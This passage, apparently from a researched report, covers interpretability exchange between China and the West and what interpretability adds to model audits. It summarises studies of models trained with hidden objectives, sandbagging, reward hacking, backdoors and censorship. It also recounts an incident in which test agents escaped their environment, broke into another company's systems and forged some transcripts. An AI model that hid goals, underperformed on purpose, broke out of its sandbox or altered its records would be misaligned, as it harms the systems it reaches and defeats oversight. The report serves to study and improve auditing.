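The joint review of August 2025, whose contributors all came from Western organisations, names more than a dozen outside papers in its text but none from Fudan. Some of its references are bare links, so one of them may lead to a Fudan paper. Lindsey and colleagues noted that nobody had yet reproduced Anthropic's new attention work on open models, and invited community contributions. The Fudan team had published Lorsa, trained on two open models, four months earlier, and its graphs for Qwen3-1.7B reached Neuronpedia eight months later.

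## What helps and what hinders exchange between the two communities?

The Fudan team could study Meta's Llama, and an American website could later show its graphs for Alibaba's Qwen, because both companies had published their models' weights. Published weights are probably the most useful channel between China and the West for interpretability research, because two groups that download the same weights can repeat each other's experiments without a visa, a joint grant or any direct contact.

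The two communities also share software, including PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building and studying neural networks. PyTorch began at Meta and now belongs to a foundation. In *Eight Days in China*, White describes several years of contact with Chinese researchers through the foundation's projects and conference.

The channel works only as long as companies keep releasing weights. Interconnected's *ChinAI Mood April 26 May 4 2026* (2026), a newsletter post about a nine-day tour of Chinese AI labs, reports that the labs disagree about whether to release models with a trillion parameters or more. Some would rather sell access through their own cloud services, since hardly anyone can run such large models on their own machines. If more labs do this, outsiders will still be able to test how the largest Chinese models behave, but not record their activations.

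### Careers across borders

Some researchers bring methods with them when they move between countries. Quanshi Zhang, who leads the interaction research in Shanghai, earned his doctorate at the University of Tokyo and then worked at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), where he helped design image networks in which each internal filter responds to one part of an object, such as an animal's head. He joined Shanghai Jiao Tong University in 2018 and later began studying interactions.

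Bolei Zhou moved in the other direction, from a first degree at Shanghai Jiao Tong to a doctorate at MIT, where he and David Bau developed Network Dissection, published in 2017. The method compares the image regions that activate a neuron most strongly with regions that people have labelled "lamp", "grass" and so on, then gives the neuron the label whose regions overlap best. Bau later co-wrote the ROME paper. Zhou taught in Hong Kong before moving to UCLA.

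Multinational laboratories can have a similar effect without anyone leaving the country. Damai Dai worked on knowledge neurons as an intern at Microsoft and later joined DeepSeek.

All three careers connect China with Western universities and companies, but not with the Western safety community. Zhang had left UCLA before the Circuits thread began, and Zhou's early work was in computer vision. A few well-known cases also aren't evidence of how common such moves are.

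Fewer Chinese researchers may now be studying abroad. The newsletter Interconnected found that most of the young researchers at China's leading labs had never done so. A computer science professor at a leading American public university told The Wire China that it had become very hard to find applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University. The first account is about people who build models and the second is about one department, so neither is strong evidence about interpretability in particular.

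### Lectures, meetings and the Tsinghua hub

Western safety ideas had reached some senior Chinese scientists by 2021. That year Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen, who both advised the government on AI, published an article with colleagues on the risks of artificial general intelligence. It summarised possible approaches to alignment from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and cited other standard works of the Western safety community.

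Concordia AI then translated writings on alignment into Chinese and held what it described as China's first lecture series on the subject. The speakers included Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah and Jacob Steinhardt, all established Western safety researchers. To share Chinese work abroad, it also publishes an English newsletter and maintains a public database of Chinese safety papers. It hosted its own forum on safety and governance at the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to its *Special Edition*.

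Other meetings have brought together more senior people. Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua started the International Dialogues on AI Safety in 2023 with the Western scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*, the fifth dialogue took place in London in 2026, after earlier ones in Oxford, Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Singapore has served as neutral ground. It hosted ICLR in April 2025, and at a separate meeting there, researchers from China, the United States and other countries agreed on priorities for safety research. Such meetings produce shared statements and personal contacts, but doctoral students who train sparse autoencoders are unlikely to attend.

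A safety hub meant for researchers at that level opened at Tsinghua's College of AI in July 2026. The hub, 清智人工智能安全枢纽, launched with an international academic symposium (Tsinghua University, 2026). The fullest account in English comes from The Cognitive Revolution, whose host, Nathan Labenz, attended. Speakers repeatedly named Constellation in Berkeley and LISA in London as models for the hub. They planned to invite foreign researchers to work in Beijing for a time, and to pay for their own students to visit hubs abroad. One of the five founding board members was a European professor who was taking a post at Tsinghua.

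Labenz did not fully understand where the money came from. The organisers said it was neither government nor university money, so he assumed it was philanthropic. If so, the hub is an early exception to the lack of private safety funding in China that he describes in the same episode.

The research presented that day cited Apollo Research, METR, Palisade Research and the UK's AI Security Institute as earlier work or inspiration. These organisations are better known for testing models' behaviour than for explaining the mechanisms behind it. The hub may therefore do more for safety evaluations than for interpretability. As of late 2026, it is too new to judge by its results.

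### Do Chinese researchers read more Western work than the reverse?

Labenz thinks people in China follow Western AI safety work. He cites the slides at Tsinghua and the large Chinese company whose AI agent writes a daily report on American safety debates. By contrast, he could find no English-language coverage of the hub's launch.

Other visitors formed a similar impression. Interconnected describes young researchers who spend a lot of time on X, which China blocks, and discuss technical subjects in English without much difficulty. Afra Wang's *Topology of "China AI"* (2025) is an interview with an engineer at a large Chinese technology company who debates on LessWrong and uses English more at work than he did as a student in California. Wang adds that information from China does not reach America systematically.

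This is thin evidence for a claim about two communities. The daily report comes from one company, which Labenz does not name, and Wang's engineer is one anonymous man she interviewed because he impressed her. Chinese researchers who meet foreign visitors probably follow foreign work more closely than their colleagues do, and speakers at an international event have good reason to mention their guests' organisations. The lack of coverage in English-language news outlets doesn't show what Western researchers read, since newspapers rarely report the opening of a university centre anywhere.

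The NeurIPS citation counts give the claim some support, though they aren't specific to interpretability. But the Western safety literature is older and probably larger, so even a reader with no preference for either country would read more of it. Nobody seems to have asked interpretability researchers in both places what they read. The direction of the claim is probably right, but there is no good basis for "far more".

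People can read a lot about another country and still misunderstand it. Wang's engineer complained that people in Chinese AI treat every setback at Meta or OpenAI as a sign of collapse and underestimate how much talent those companies have. The Chinese headline that overstated Goodfire's results on neurons is a small example from interpretability.

Language is a bigger barrier for Western researchers than for Chinese researchers, who need English for their careers. Few Western researchers have a professional reason to learn Chinese. Translation software has made Chinese papers easy to read, but readers first have to know the papers exist. Conversation is harder to follow. At the Shanghai conference, Labenz listened to one panel through live interpretation and could not work out what the speakers were discussing.

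### Sanctions, visas and the 2026 conferences

The NeurIPS dispute began when the conference's handbook, published on 23 March 2026, linked to a US government database of organisations under many kinds of restriction, including the Chinese AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk. The organisers withdrew the link four days later. NeurIPS (2026) apologised, blamed a misunderstanding between its foundation and its lawyers, and explained that the database went well beyond what the law required of the conference. According to The Wire China, the corrected rule applies only to those on a list aimed at terrorists and drug traffickers.

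The Chinese response continued after the rule ended. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reports that senior researchers resigned from roles at the conference and that the China Computer Federation urged members to keep away unless the policy changed. On the day of the apology, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) stopped accepting applications for funds to attend. CAST also announced in its *Statement* (2026) that NeurIPS 2026 papers would no longer count as representative achievements in applications for its own projects. However, it still accepts the papers' academic influence if a Chinese scientific society has evaluated them fairly. The Wire China found in April that CAST had kept to its position despite the apology.

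It is not known whether this reduced Chinese participation, because no count of submissions by country has confirmed a fall. A former NeurIPS area chair told The Wire China that many colleagues had decided not to submit because they feared a paper there would look politically incorrect and harm their careers. Another researcher was undecided about submitting. Both spoke anonymously, weeks before the May deadline.

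Some Chinese participation is certain. The organising committee includes people from Peking University and the Chinese company Ant Group. 网易's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026) reports that Liu Tieyan is the first invited speaker from a mainland Chinese university or research institute. Liu spent much of his career at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing.

The China Computer Federation had lowered the rank of IJCAI, a long-established AI conference, in its list of recommended venues. Chinese authors nevertheless submitted more papers to IJCAI 2026 than authors from any other country, according to *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*, a report by the Chinese technology news site 雷峰网. Many of them could not attend because of visas. Losing official credit may therefore deter fewer authors than the anonymous accounts suggest, while visa problems keep people away even after their papers are accepted. These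 authors can still publish, but they miss conversations that might lead to joint papers.

NeurIPS will take place in Sydney, Atlanta and Paris between 6 and 13 December 2026, so authors who cannot get an American visa can go to Sydney or Paris instead. However, conferences may be becoming less useful. More than one Chinese lab told Interconnected that looking for ideas at conferences had become a waste of time because papers take so long to appear. Companies still go to conferences to hire. 雷峰网's *ICML 2026现场直击* describes large Chinese firms competing for recruits at ICML in Seoul.

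Fear also discourages contact that no rule forbids. The first Trump administration's China Initiative was meant to stop economic espionage but mainly targeted scholars of Chinese heritage. Mengye Ren of New York University, communications chair of NeurIPS in 2025, told The Wire China that colleagues now wonder whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications and found that joint AI research by the two countries peaked in 2019. That timing fits an explanation based on political tension, but the pandemic closed borders the following year and must account for some of the decline.

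### Chips, closed models and accusations of theft

American chip controls limit what Chinese researchers can study. According to Interconnected, most Chinese labs in spring 2026 were still using Nvidia chips they had bought before the controls tightened, and some legally rented more computing power from cloud providers. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 now restricts such rentals. The law firm Morrison Foerster says the rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

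Universities have even less computing power than companies, so professors send doctoral students to company labs for a year or two, where they can run larger experiments and still publish. This probably leads to more interpretability work on the models a company wants to improve. Zhang's group in Shanghai said it did not test its theory on larger models because it lacked resources. Many Western academics have the same problem, though they can at least rent as much computing power as they can afford.

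Access to American models is restricted too, but less effectively. Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, written by another member of Interconnected's travel group, reports that most Chinese AI developers used Claude enthusiastically, although it is nominally banned in China. Interpretability researchers need such models mainly as assistants. The Fudan team, for example, had GPT-4o rate how readable its features were. Researchers could use a Chinese model instead, but their ratings would be harder to compare with Western ones.

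The restrictions may tighten because of a dispute over distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Next Web reported that in September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". One of the six was Alibaba, whose Qwen models and autoencoders Western researchers use. No interpretability project is publicly known to have ended as a result. A year earlier, Wang's engineer had described a subtler problem, that Americans who dismiss Chinese engineering as stolen have no reason to study it.

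### Obstacles particular to interpretability

Visas, sanctions and chip controls affect every branch of AI, but some of them affect interpretability less than most other branches. Much of its research uses small open models, which a university can run on a few chips it already owns.

Interpretability research suffers more than research on behaviour when a company keeps its weights private. Researchers anywhere can check a published claim about Claude's behaviour by questioning it, but only Anthropic's staff and the people they admit can check a claim about its features. This restricts professors in Shanghai and Chicago equally, but the professor in Chicago, or a student there, might spend a year at Anthropic, while someone in Shanghai would have to emigrate to do so.

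The safety community's forums are another obstacle, mainly because a Chinese academic gets no credit for posting on LessWrong and many of the posts there assume a concern about catastrophe that may seem strange to an outsider. Access and language are smaller difficulties, since anyone who reads English can follow the site. Interconnects reports that many researchers at Chinese labs seemed confused when asked about long-term risks. The post first attributed this to humility, but a later correction attributed it instead to an upbringing in a system that discourages debate about how society should change. Interconnected reports the view that making AI safe is the government's job.

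Both newsletters describe the same trip, so they count as roughly one piece of evidence. The people the visitors met build models rather than study safety, and a reader who claimed to work at one of the labs warned Interconnects that staff do not show visitors everything. Still, the accounts suggest how researchers can adopt a method without adopting its purpose. For example, a student in Hangzhou can learn from a Western paper how to train a sparse autoencoder without ever considering whether the model is deceiving anyone.

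Interpretability may also be one of the easier safety subjects for the two communities to discuss. In early 2022 an analyst at Concordia AI observed that many Chinese safety researchers were working on interpretability and robustness rather than on how to specify an AI system's goals. Chinese scientists already wanted to understand neural networks for their own reasons, so a Western visitor could talk to them about features and circuits without first persuading them that AI might cause a catastrophe.

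## What can interpretability add to the audit of a model, including a foreign one?

In a model audit, someone other than the team that built a model examines it against stated safety questions. Companies also call their own pre-release checks "audits", and most of the evidence about auditing methods comes from these checks or from staged games. Outside auditors usually get less access than staff, so they probably couldn't do better than these results with the same tools.

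### Steps and access

An auditor starts by choosing a question that evidence could settle, such as whether a model writes less secure code for some customers than for others. Asking whether the model is safe would be too vague. The auditor then establishes which version of the model the findings will apply to, and searches widely for odd behaviour. The auditor forms hypotheses from the results and tests them with fresh prompts or by changing something inside the model. If the tests support a hypothesis, the auditor looks for the cause, such as a faulty batch of training data. Finally, the auditor reports the findings and anything the developer withheld.

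Interpretability is useful mainly in the middle of this process, for suggesting hypotheses and checking explanations. Its uses there depend on the auditor's access to the model.

| Access | What the auditor can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send prompts and read the answers | Only behaviour that the prompts bring out is visible |
| Partial | Also use whatever extras the developer allows, such as the model's written reasoning, the probabilities of words, or tools that staff run on request | The developer decides what to show |
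| White-box | Read and change activations, retrain the model, and compare its weights with another model's | It takes hardware and expertise |

The boundaries between types of access are loose. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) classifies forcing a model to begin its answer with certain words as a black-box technique because it involves no activations, but an ordinary chat window doesn't allow it. Someone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access to it but usually can't see the data its developer trained it on.

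### The hidden-objective experiment

In March 2025 Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit its reward model, a second model that scores answers during training. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused the trained model, it first learned from invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, like including chocolate in recipes, and others were harmful, like not telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and hide this.

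Four teams who knew none of this then investigated the model. The three that had its weights and training data discovered the hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only send prompts, did not. The successful teams used SAEs, searches of the training data, and attempts to trick the model into revealing the objective.

The three teams received the weights and the data together, so this result can't show which mattered more, though people often cite it as a success for interpretability. Later experiments at Anthropic suggest that the data mattered more. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the human teams with an AI agent that could chat with the model, analyse data and use interpretability tools. The agent solved the game 13% of the time, partly because it tended to fixate on its first ideas. Combining the findings of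 many agents raised this to 42%.

SAEs helped these agents only when trained on the same data as the model. If the SAE's training text lacked the invented Oxford documents, the agents failed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspect that SAEs worked largely as a complicated search engine for incriminating documents. An auditor would need those documents to train such an SAE, and could then simply search them directly.

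Anthropic later tested its own method for translating activations into text, using a translator trained only on general text. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with the translator but no access to the training data uncovered the model's motive 12% to 15% of the time. Without the translator, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then read the translated activations, some of which described this as a known reward-model bias.

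This is the best evidence so far that internals alone can reveal a hidden motive, but the success rate is low and the method needs some luck. A translator trained on a later layer produced references to individual biases but not to the reward model that connected them. The researchers had also changed the marking rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, which is reasonable but probably favoured their tool. When agents could search the text from the first stage of training, ordinary search worked well and the translator added nothing. Agents with all the training data did worse than those with only this first part, because they assumed that the problem had arisen later and mostly searched the later data.

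### Do simpler methods work as well?

A test on one model with one secret is narrow. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. The behaviours include flattering every user, subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. The researchers implanted each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, and then trained each model in one of two ways not to confess.

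An AI agent investigated each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The most useful additions did not involve activations. In the best one, a helper model wrote many varied openings and the audited model continued them as plain text rather than chat, which raised the success rate to 58.0%. Two similar methods also helped. Making the model continue an answer that someone else had begun raised the rate to 51.6%, and making it write the user's next message raised it to 53.2%.

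SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit on average. Steering the model towards honesty cut the agent's success rate to 22.3%, because steered models often confessed to faults they did not have and the agent followed these false leads. The white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by three to four points on models with the stronger training against confession.

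SAEs helped in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 attempts by chat and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, which showed features related to AI governance. But two of the black-box methods found it in 15 attempts. In another case, the SAE showed features about the format of programming problems, a good clue that the model cheats on coding tests. The agent ignored it and kept asking general questions about puzzles. Some of the weakness therefore lies in the agent, a fairly small Claude model, and a better investigator might get more from the same evidence.

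The averages also make black-box methods look stronger than they are. Plain-text continuation did best on models trained on documents, reaching 86.6% in one group, presumably because the models reproduced text like those documents. No training documents would describe a flaw that arose by accident. On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and had the stronger training against confession, no tool of either kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

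*How to train your model organism* (2026) also found mixed results, using models with planted biases in a clinical setting. All three interpretability tools helped an agent find racial bias, but steering made the agent worse at finding age bias. Without the tools, the agent's success correlated strongly (0.79) with how often a model stated its bias in its outputs. This suggests that reading activations is most useful for models whose outputs don't reveal what they are doing.

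A model can hide its abilities by sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test of them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) found that black-box access was not enough to identify such models. The most dependable way to restore their full performance was to train them a little further on the task. That requires access to the weights but no understanding of what they do, so white-box access can help an auditor even if interpretability fails.

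Google DeepMind's negative results on SAEs came from a related task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompts not found in the training examples. A simple linear probe on the activations did better than a classifier built on SAE features. This counts against SAEs more than against reading activations, since the probe also reads activations. Probes have also become practical monitors. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies cheating on tasks, and that probes need little enough compute to detect it in real time. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result.

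White-box methods seem to work best when an auditor can compare a model with an earlier version. Minder and colleagues (2025) had an AI agent examine how extra training on a narrow subject changed a model's activations. The agent identified the subject significantly more accurately than agents that could only send prompts. Shone and Dunlap made a similar comparison neuron by neuron and used it to help an auditor find backdoors and other planted behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that such narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model, so faults that develop more gradually may be harder to find.

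Shone and Dunlap also examined public models whose makers had tried to remove dangerous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the removal methods seemed to hide the knowledge rather than delete it. A model with hidden knowledge could pass a test of what it knows and still be dangerous if someone recovered that knowledge. An auditor of an open-weight model would want to know whether the knowledge is still there, and the model's behaviour alone might not show it.

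### Interpretability in real audits

Developers already use these tools before releasing models, most clearly to check whether a model has recognised that it is being tested. Anthropic found signs of this in translated activations on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. The figure was 16% in a test of whether Claude would do something destructive while coding, although Claude's output never mentioned this suspicion.

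These percentages are useful for comparing tests, but they do not measure how often a model believes something. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response if any translation mentioned a test. In a test where the model had the chance to blackmail an engineer, this method found less awareness than the model expressed in writing. The translations can also include invented details, such as a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. The team therefore looks for recurring themes and does not rely on single details.

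The method has also helped trace a fault to its source. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian or another language to people writing in English. The translations suggested that the model had inferred, on slight evidence, that the user was not a native speaker. The researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. Alibaba's Qwen team had stopped a similar fault, in which one of its models slipped into Chinese, by suppressing a feature. Anthropic could find the cause of its model's fault only because it had access to its own training data.

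In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that Anthropic was building production monitors on tools that turn activations into text, but that these tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Outside reviewers are cautious too. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not capable enough to do such harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. This judgement covers all of Anthropic's evidence, including behavioural tests, not just interpretability.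 But Anthropic has one of the strongest interpretability teams anywhere, and its evidence still did not satisfy the reviewers.

The review was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Deeper access can come with heavier restrictions on what an auditor may publish. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material, but readers can't check the reasoning.

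Investigators of a serious incident may have to do without interpretability. In July 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another American safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts. Henry (2026) points out in the blog post *Unread, Not Unreadable* that METR's 91-page report does not contain the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic". The investigators could not even send prompts to the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either.

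Reading transcripts was an uncertain substitute, because the agents had looked for ways to alter them. METR found successful forgeries, all on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and could not rule out that it had missed better ones. An activation record would presumably have been harder to alter, if anyone had kept one. But existing tools are weakest on activations from long tasks involving many agents, as Henry acknowledges, so it is unclear how much such a record would have revealed.

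### Comparing Chinese models with American ones

An auditor of a foreign model can rarely interview its developers or search its training data, but if the weights are public, the auditor can compare the model's internals with those of a more familiar model. Such comparisons, called model diffing, usually involve two versions of the same model, whose activations are easy to match up. Models from different companies are harder to compare because they arrange their activations differently and may store a different number of values for each token.

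A crosscoder deals with this by learning one dictionary of features for both models. Given the activations x_A and x_B that two models compute for the same text, it finds one set of feature strengths f and rebuilds both lists from it:

x_A ≈ Σ f_i a_i and x_B ≈ Σ f_i b_i, summed over all features i

Here a_i is the direction that feature i adds in model A, and b_i is its direction in model B. The relative length of the two directions shows which model the feature belongs to:

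R_i = ‖a_i‖ / (‖a_i‖ + ‖b_i‖)

If a "France" feature's direction has length 2 in both models, R is 0.5 and the models share the feature. If the length is 1.9 in model A and 0.1 in model B, R is 0.95 and the feature belongs almost entirely to model A.

Ordinary crosscoders tend to miss such features because training rewards accurate reconstruction of both models, and a shared feature helps with both. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, therefore divided the dictionary into a shared section and a private section for each model. A feature in one model's private section can't help reconstruct the other, so training doesn't push it to become shared. On artificial data with known answers, this version found more of the differences but generally also raised more false alarms. The researchers consider this worthwhile for an auditor, who can check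 a false alarm but not a feature the method missed.

They compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen's private section they found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the feature produced something like propaganda, and suppressing it produced a more truthful answer. Narrower features corresponded to official positions on Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad. Llama's private section contained a feature for American exceptionalism. Strengthening it turned a balanced answer into a claim of American superiority, but suppressing it had no clear effect.

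Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the two main political features on 30 prompts each, and both had a strong effect in their own model but almost none in the other. They then used a separately trained linear map to translate the features' directions into the other model, but steering with the translated directions did not reproduce the behaviour. Across five training runs of the crosscoder, the Communist Party feature appeared in all five, the American one in four, and the narrower Chinese ones in two or three.

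A second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a small DeepSeek model, found a similar Communist Party feature in the DeepSeek model. This is a weaker replication than it seems, because DeepSeek built that model on the base version of Qwen3-8B. GPT-OSS had a feature that controlled refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. When the researchers strengthened it, the model refused on copyright grounds to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

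The copyright feature probably shows the method's value better than the political features do, because Jiralerspong and Bricken had not known about the copyright difference. Earlier research had led them to expect political features, and anyone can discover Qwen's reluctance to discuss Tiananmen by asking it. However, most of the features in the private sections did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The researchers had to filter them for potentially worrying ones and then test those by steering, so they recommend the method only for initial screening.

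The political result is easy to overstate. A private feature is a direction in one model with no simple counterpart in the other, and Llama may well represent the same idea in another way. The study doesn't address where the features came from, so an auditor can't learn from it whether Alibaba trained Qwen to follow the party's line or Qwen absorbed it from Chinese text. The study also relied on an American model, Claude Opus 4.1, to judge what counted as ideological, and a Chinese auditor with the same software might have started with the feature for American exceptionalism.

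Simpler comparisons may work as well here too. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), Kempf and colleagues had a language model read two models' answers and describe how they differed. This requires no access to either model's internals.

### Censorship from the outside and the inside

The US government has so far judged Chinese models mainly by their behaviour. In September 2025, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models with American models on 19 benchmarks. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. The DeepSeek models also repeated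 four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

Figures like these are more useful than a list of features to a government office deciding whether its staff may use a model, because they measure how often something goes wrong and allow direct comparison. They don't explain why it goes wrong. CAISI also belongs to a department that promotes American industry, so a Chinese reader may wonder about its choice of tests. Anyone who doubts the results can run similar tests, since the DeepSeek weights are public.

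In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), Noels, Bied and colleagues used the six official languages of the United Nations to ask 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models about political figures. They distinguish hard censorship, such as a refusal or an error message, from soft censorship, in which the model answers but leaves out or plays down important facts. They found some censorship in models from every region, most of it tailored to the audience in the developer's own country.

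Soft censorship is harder to detect than outright refusal because an auditor has to know what is missing. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found few outright refusals by DeepSeek but many mismatches between its final answers and the reasoning it wrote before them, especially in response to prompts about the Chinese government or collective action. An auditor who can read this reasoning can therefore find some omissions without looking at activations.

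Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, studied how censorship works inside small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. They found a direction in the models' activations that controlled whether the models refused or complied, and a second direction for what they call thought suppression, in which a model skips its usual reasoning on a sensitive subject. Subtracting the second direction restored the reasoning and removed the censorship. An auditor could use such a direction to tell whether a model that refuses to discuss an event lacks information about it or is suppressing it, which the refusal alone does not reveal.

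Clever prompting can sometimes do the same. *R1dacted* (2025) assembled more than 10,000 prompts that R1 censors and found that a simple trick got around most of the censorship. It also found that the censorship passes imperfectly to other models trained on R1's output. A company could use a model that has no Chinese name but has inherited Chinese political restrictions, and might not think to test for them.

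A hidden backdoor would be harder to find than censorship because the auditor would not know which prompts to try. Comparing a model with its base version shows only what changed in later training, and for Qwen both versions come from Alibaba. Comparing Qwen with Llama produces so many harmless differences that an auditor might overlook one more odd feature. SafeSeek's search needs examples of the trigger. No published method can yet give a government confidence that a foreign model contains no backdoor.

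### What open weights leave out

An audit of a model's public weights doesn't cover the online service through which most people use the model. A Chinese company's chat service may add hidden instructions to each conversation, send some questions to a different model, or delete an answer after the model has written it. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Chinese law requires restrictions on content and that companies apply them both through training and through filters on the online service. Someone who runs DeepSeek's weights outside the company's service avoids those filters, but the restrictions from training remain. An auditor who studies only the weights could therefore find no censorship of a topic that users of the official app can't discuss. An audit of the weights also can't determine how the service stores users' conversations, which is a separate security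 question.

Missing training data are a more serious obstacle for interpretability. In the hidden-objective experiments, detection was easy with the data, but the success rate without them was 12% to 15%. A foreign auditor of Qwen normally has to work without them. Anthropic has released its activation-to-text software, with translators already trained for several open models, so auditors in either country can use the same approach. The foreign auditor lacks the data but gains independence, because Alibaba has no right to veto or redact what an outsider writes about weights it has already published. METR had to accept such terms from Anthropic.

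Studying open weights also reveals little about the models that companies keep private. The main model in the Hugging Face incident was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to sell, and some Chinese laboratories are considering whether to stop publishing their largest models. The Qwen and DeepSeek models that Jiralerspong and Bricken compared have eight billion parameters each, which makes them small enough for a university laboratory to study. A finding about one of them is at best a reason to ask questions about a private model a hundred times larger, and only the company that owns that model can let someone look inside it for answers.

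## Could China and Western countries cooperate on auditing models?

An American auditor can download Qwen and a Chinese auditor can download Llama, so each country can already examine some of the other's models without cooperating. If they cooperated, the two sides could also agree on methods, accept each other's results, or let foreign experts examine models that companies keep private.

### Institutions and shared software

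Britain and the United States have government institutes that test advanced models. China's self-described counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched in February 2025 on the sidelines of an AI summit in Paris. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it instead as a coalition of existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry. The association's main job is to represent China abroad, and its exact relationship with the Chinese government is unclear.

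The association does not test models itself, but several of its members do. According to Singer and colleagues, the members' tests cover dangers that foreign institutes also worry about, such as advice on making dangerous chemicals, as well as outputs that Beijing considers harmful to China's image. The quality of the tests is sometimes unclear. A foreign institute could negotiate with the association but would depend on a member for test results.

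China and Western countries have found it easier to share evaluation software than to belong to the same organizations. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, one of the association's members, has used Inspect, evaluation software from Britain's AI Security Institute. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) note in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which includes Britain, the United States and Singapore, used Inspect and a Singaporean program called Moonshot in a pilot joint test. China does not belong to the network and did not take part in the test.

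Allies have gone further than sharing software. In 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1, a closed model, before its release. No Chinese institute is publicly known to have had such access to an American model.

Chinese institutions have asked for more cooperation on testing. China called for interpretability research and for tests that countries would mutually recognise in the action plan on global AI governance it published in Shanghai in July 2025. In March 2026 Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory called for countries to recognise each other's evaluation results, so that a test done in one country would not have to be repeated in another.

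Scientists from both sides have supported the general idea of cooperating. The Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities that Chinese, American and other researchers agreed on in 2025, notes that rival aircraft makers work together on safety information and standards. It argues that rival AI developers and countries could likewise share some safety research without giving up a competitive advantage. But no government or company has to act on the list.

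Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which countries pursue a common goal separately, from collaboration, in which they work on it jointly. By these definitions, the o1 test was collaboration, while most of what China and Western governments have done about AI safety is coordination. China and the United States were among the 30 countries that supported an international scientific report on AI safety, published in interim form in May 2024. The report reviewed existing research, so nobody had to give foreigners access to a model.

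### From Geneva to Shenzhen

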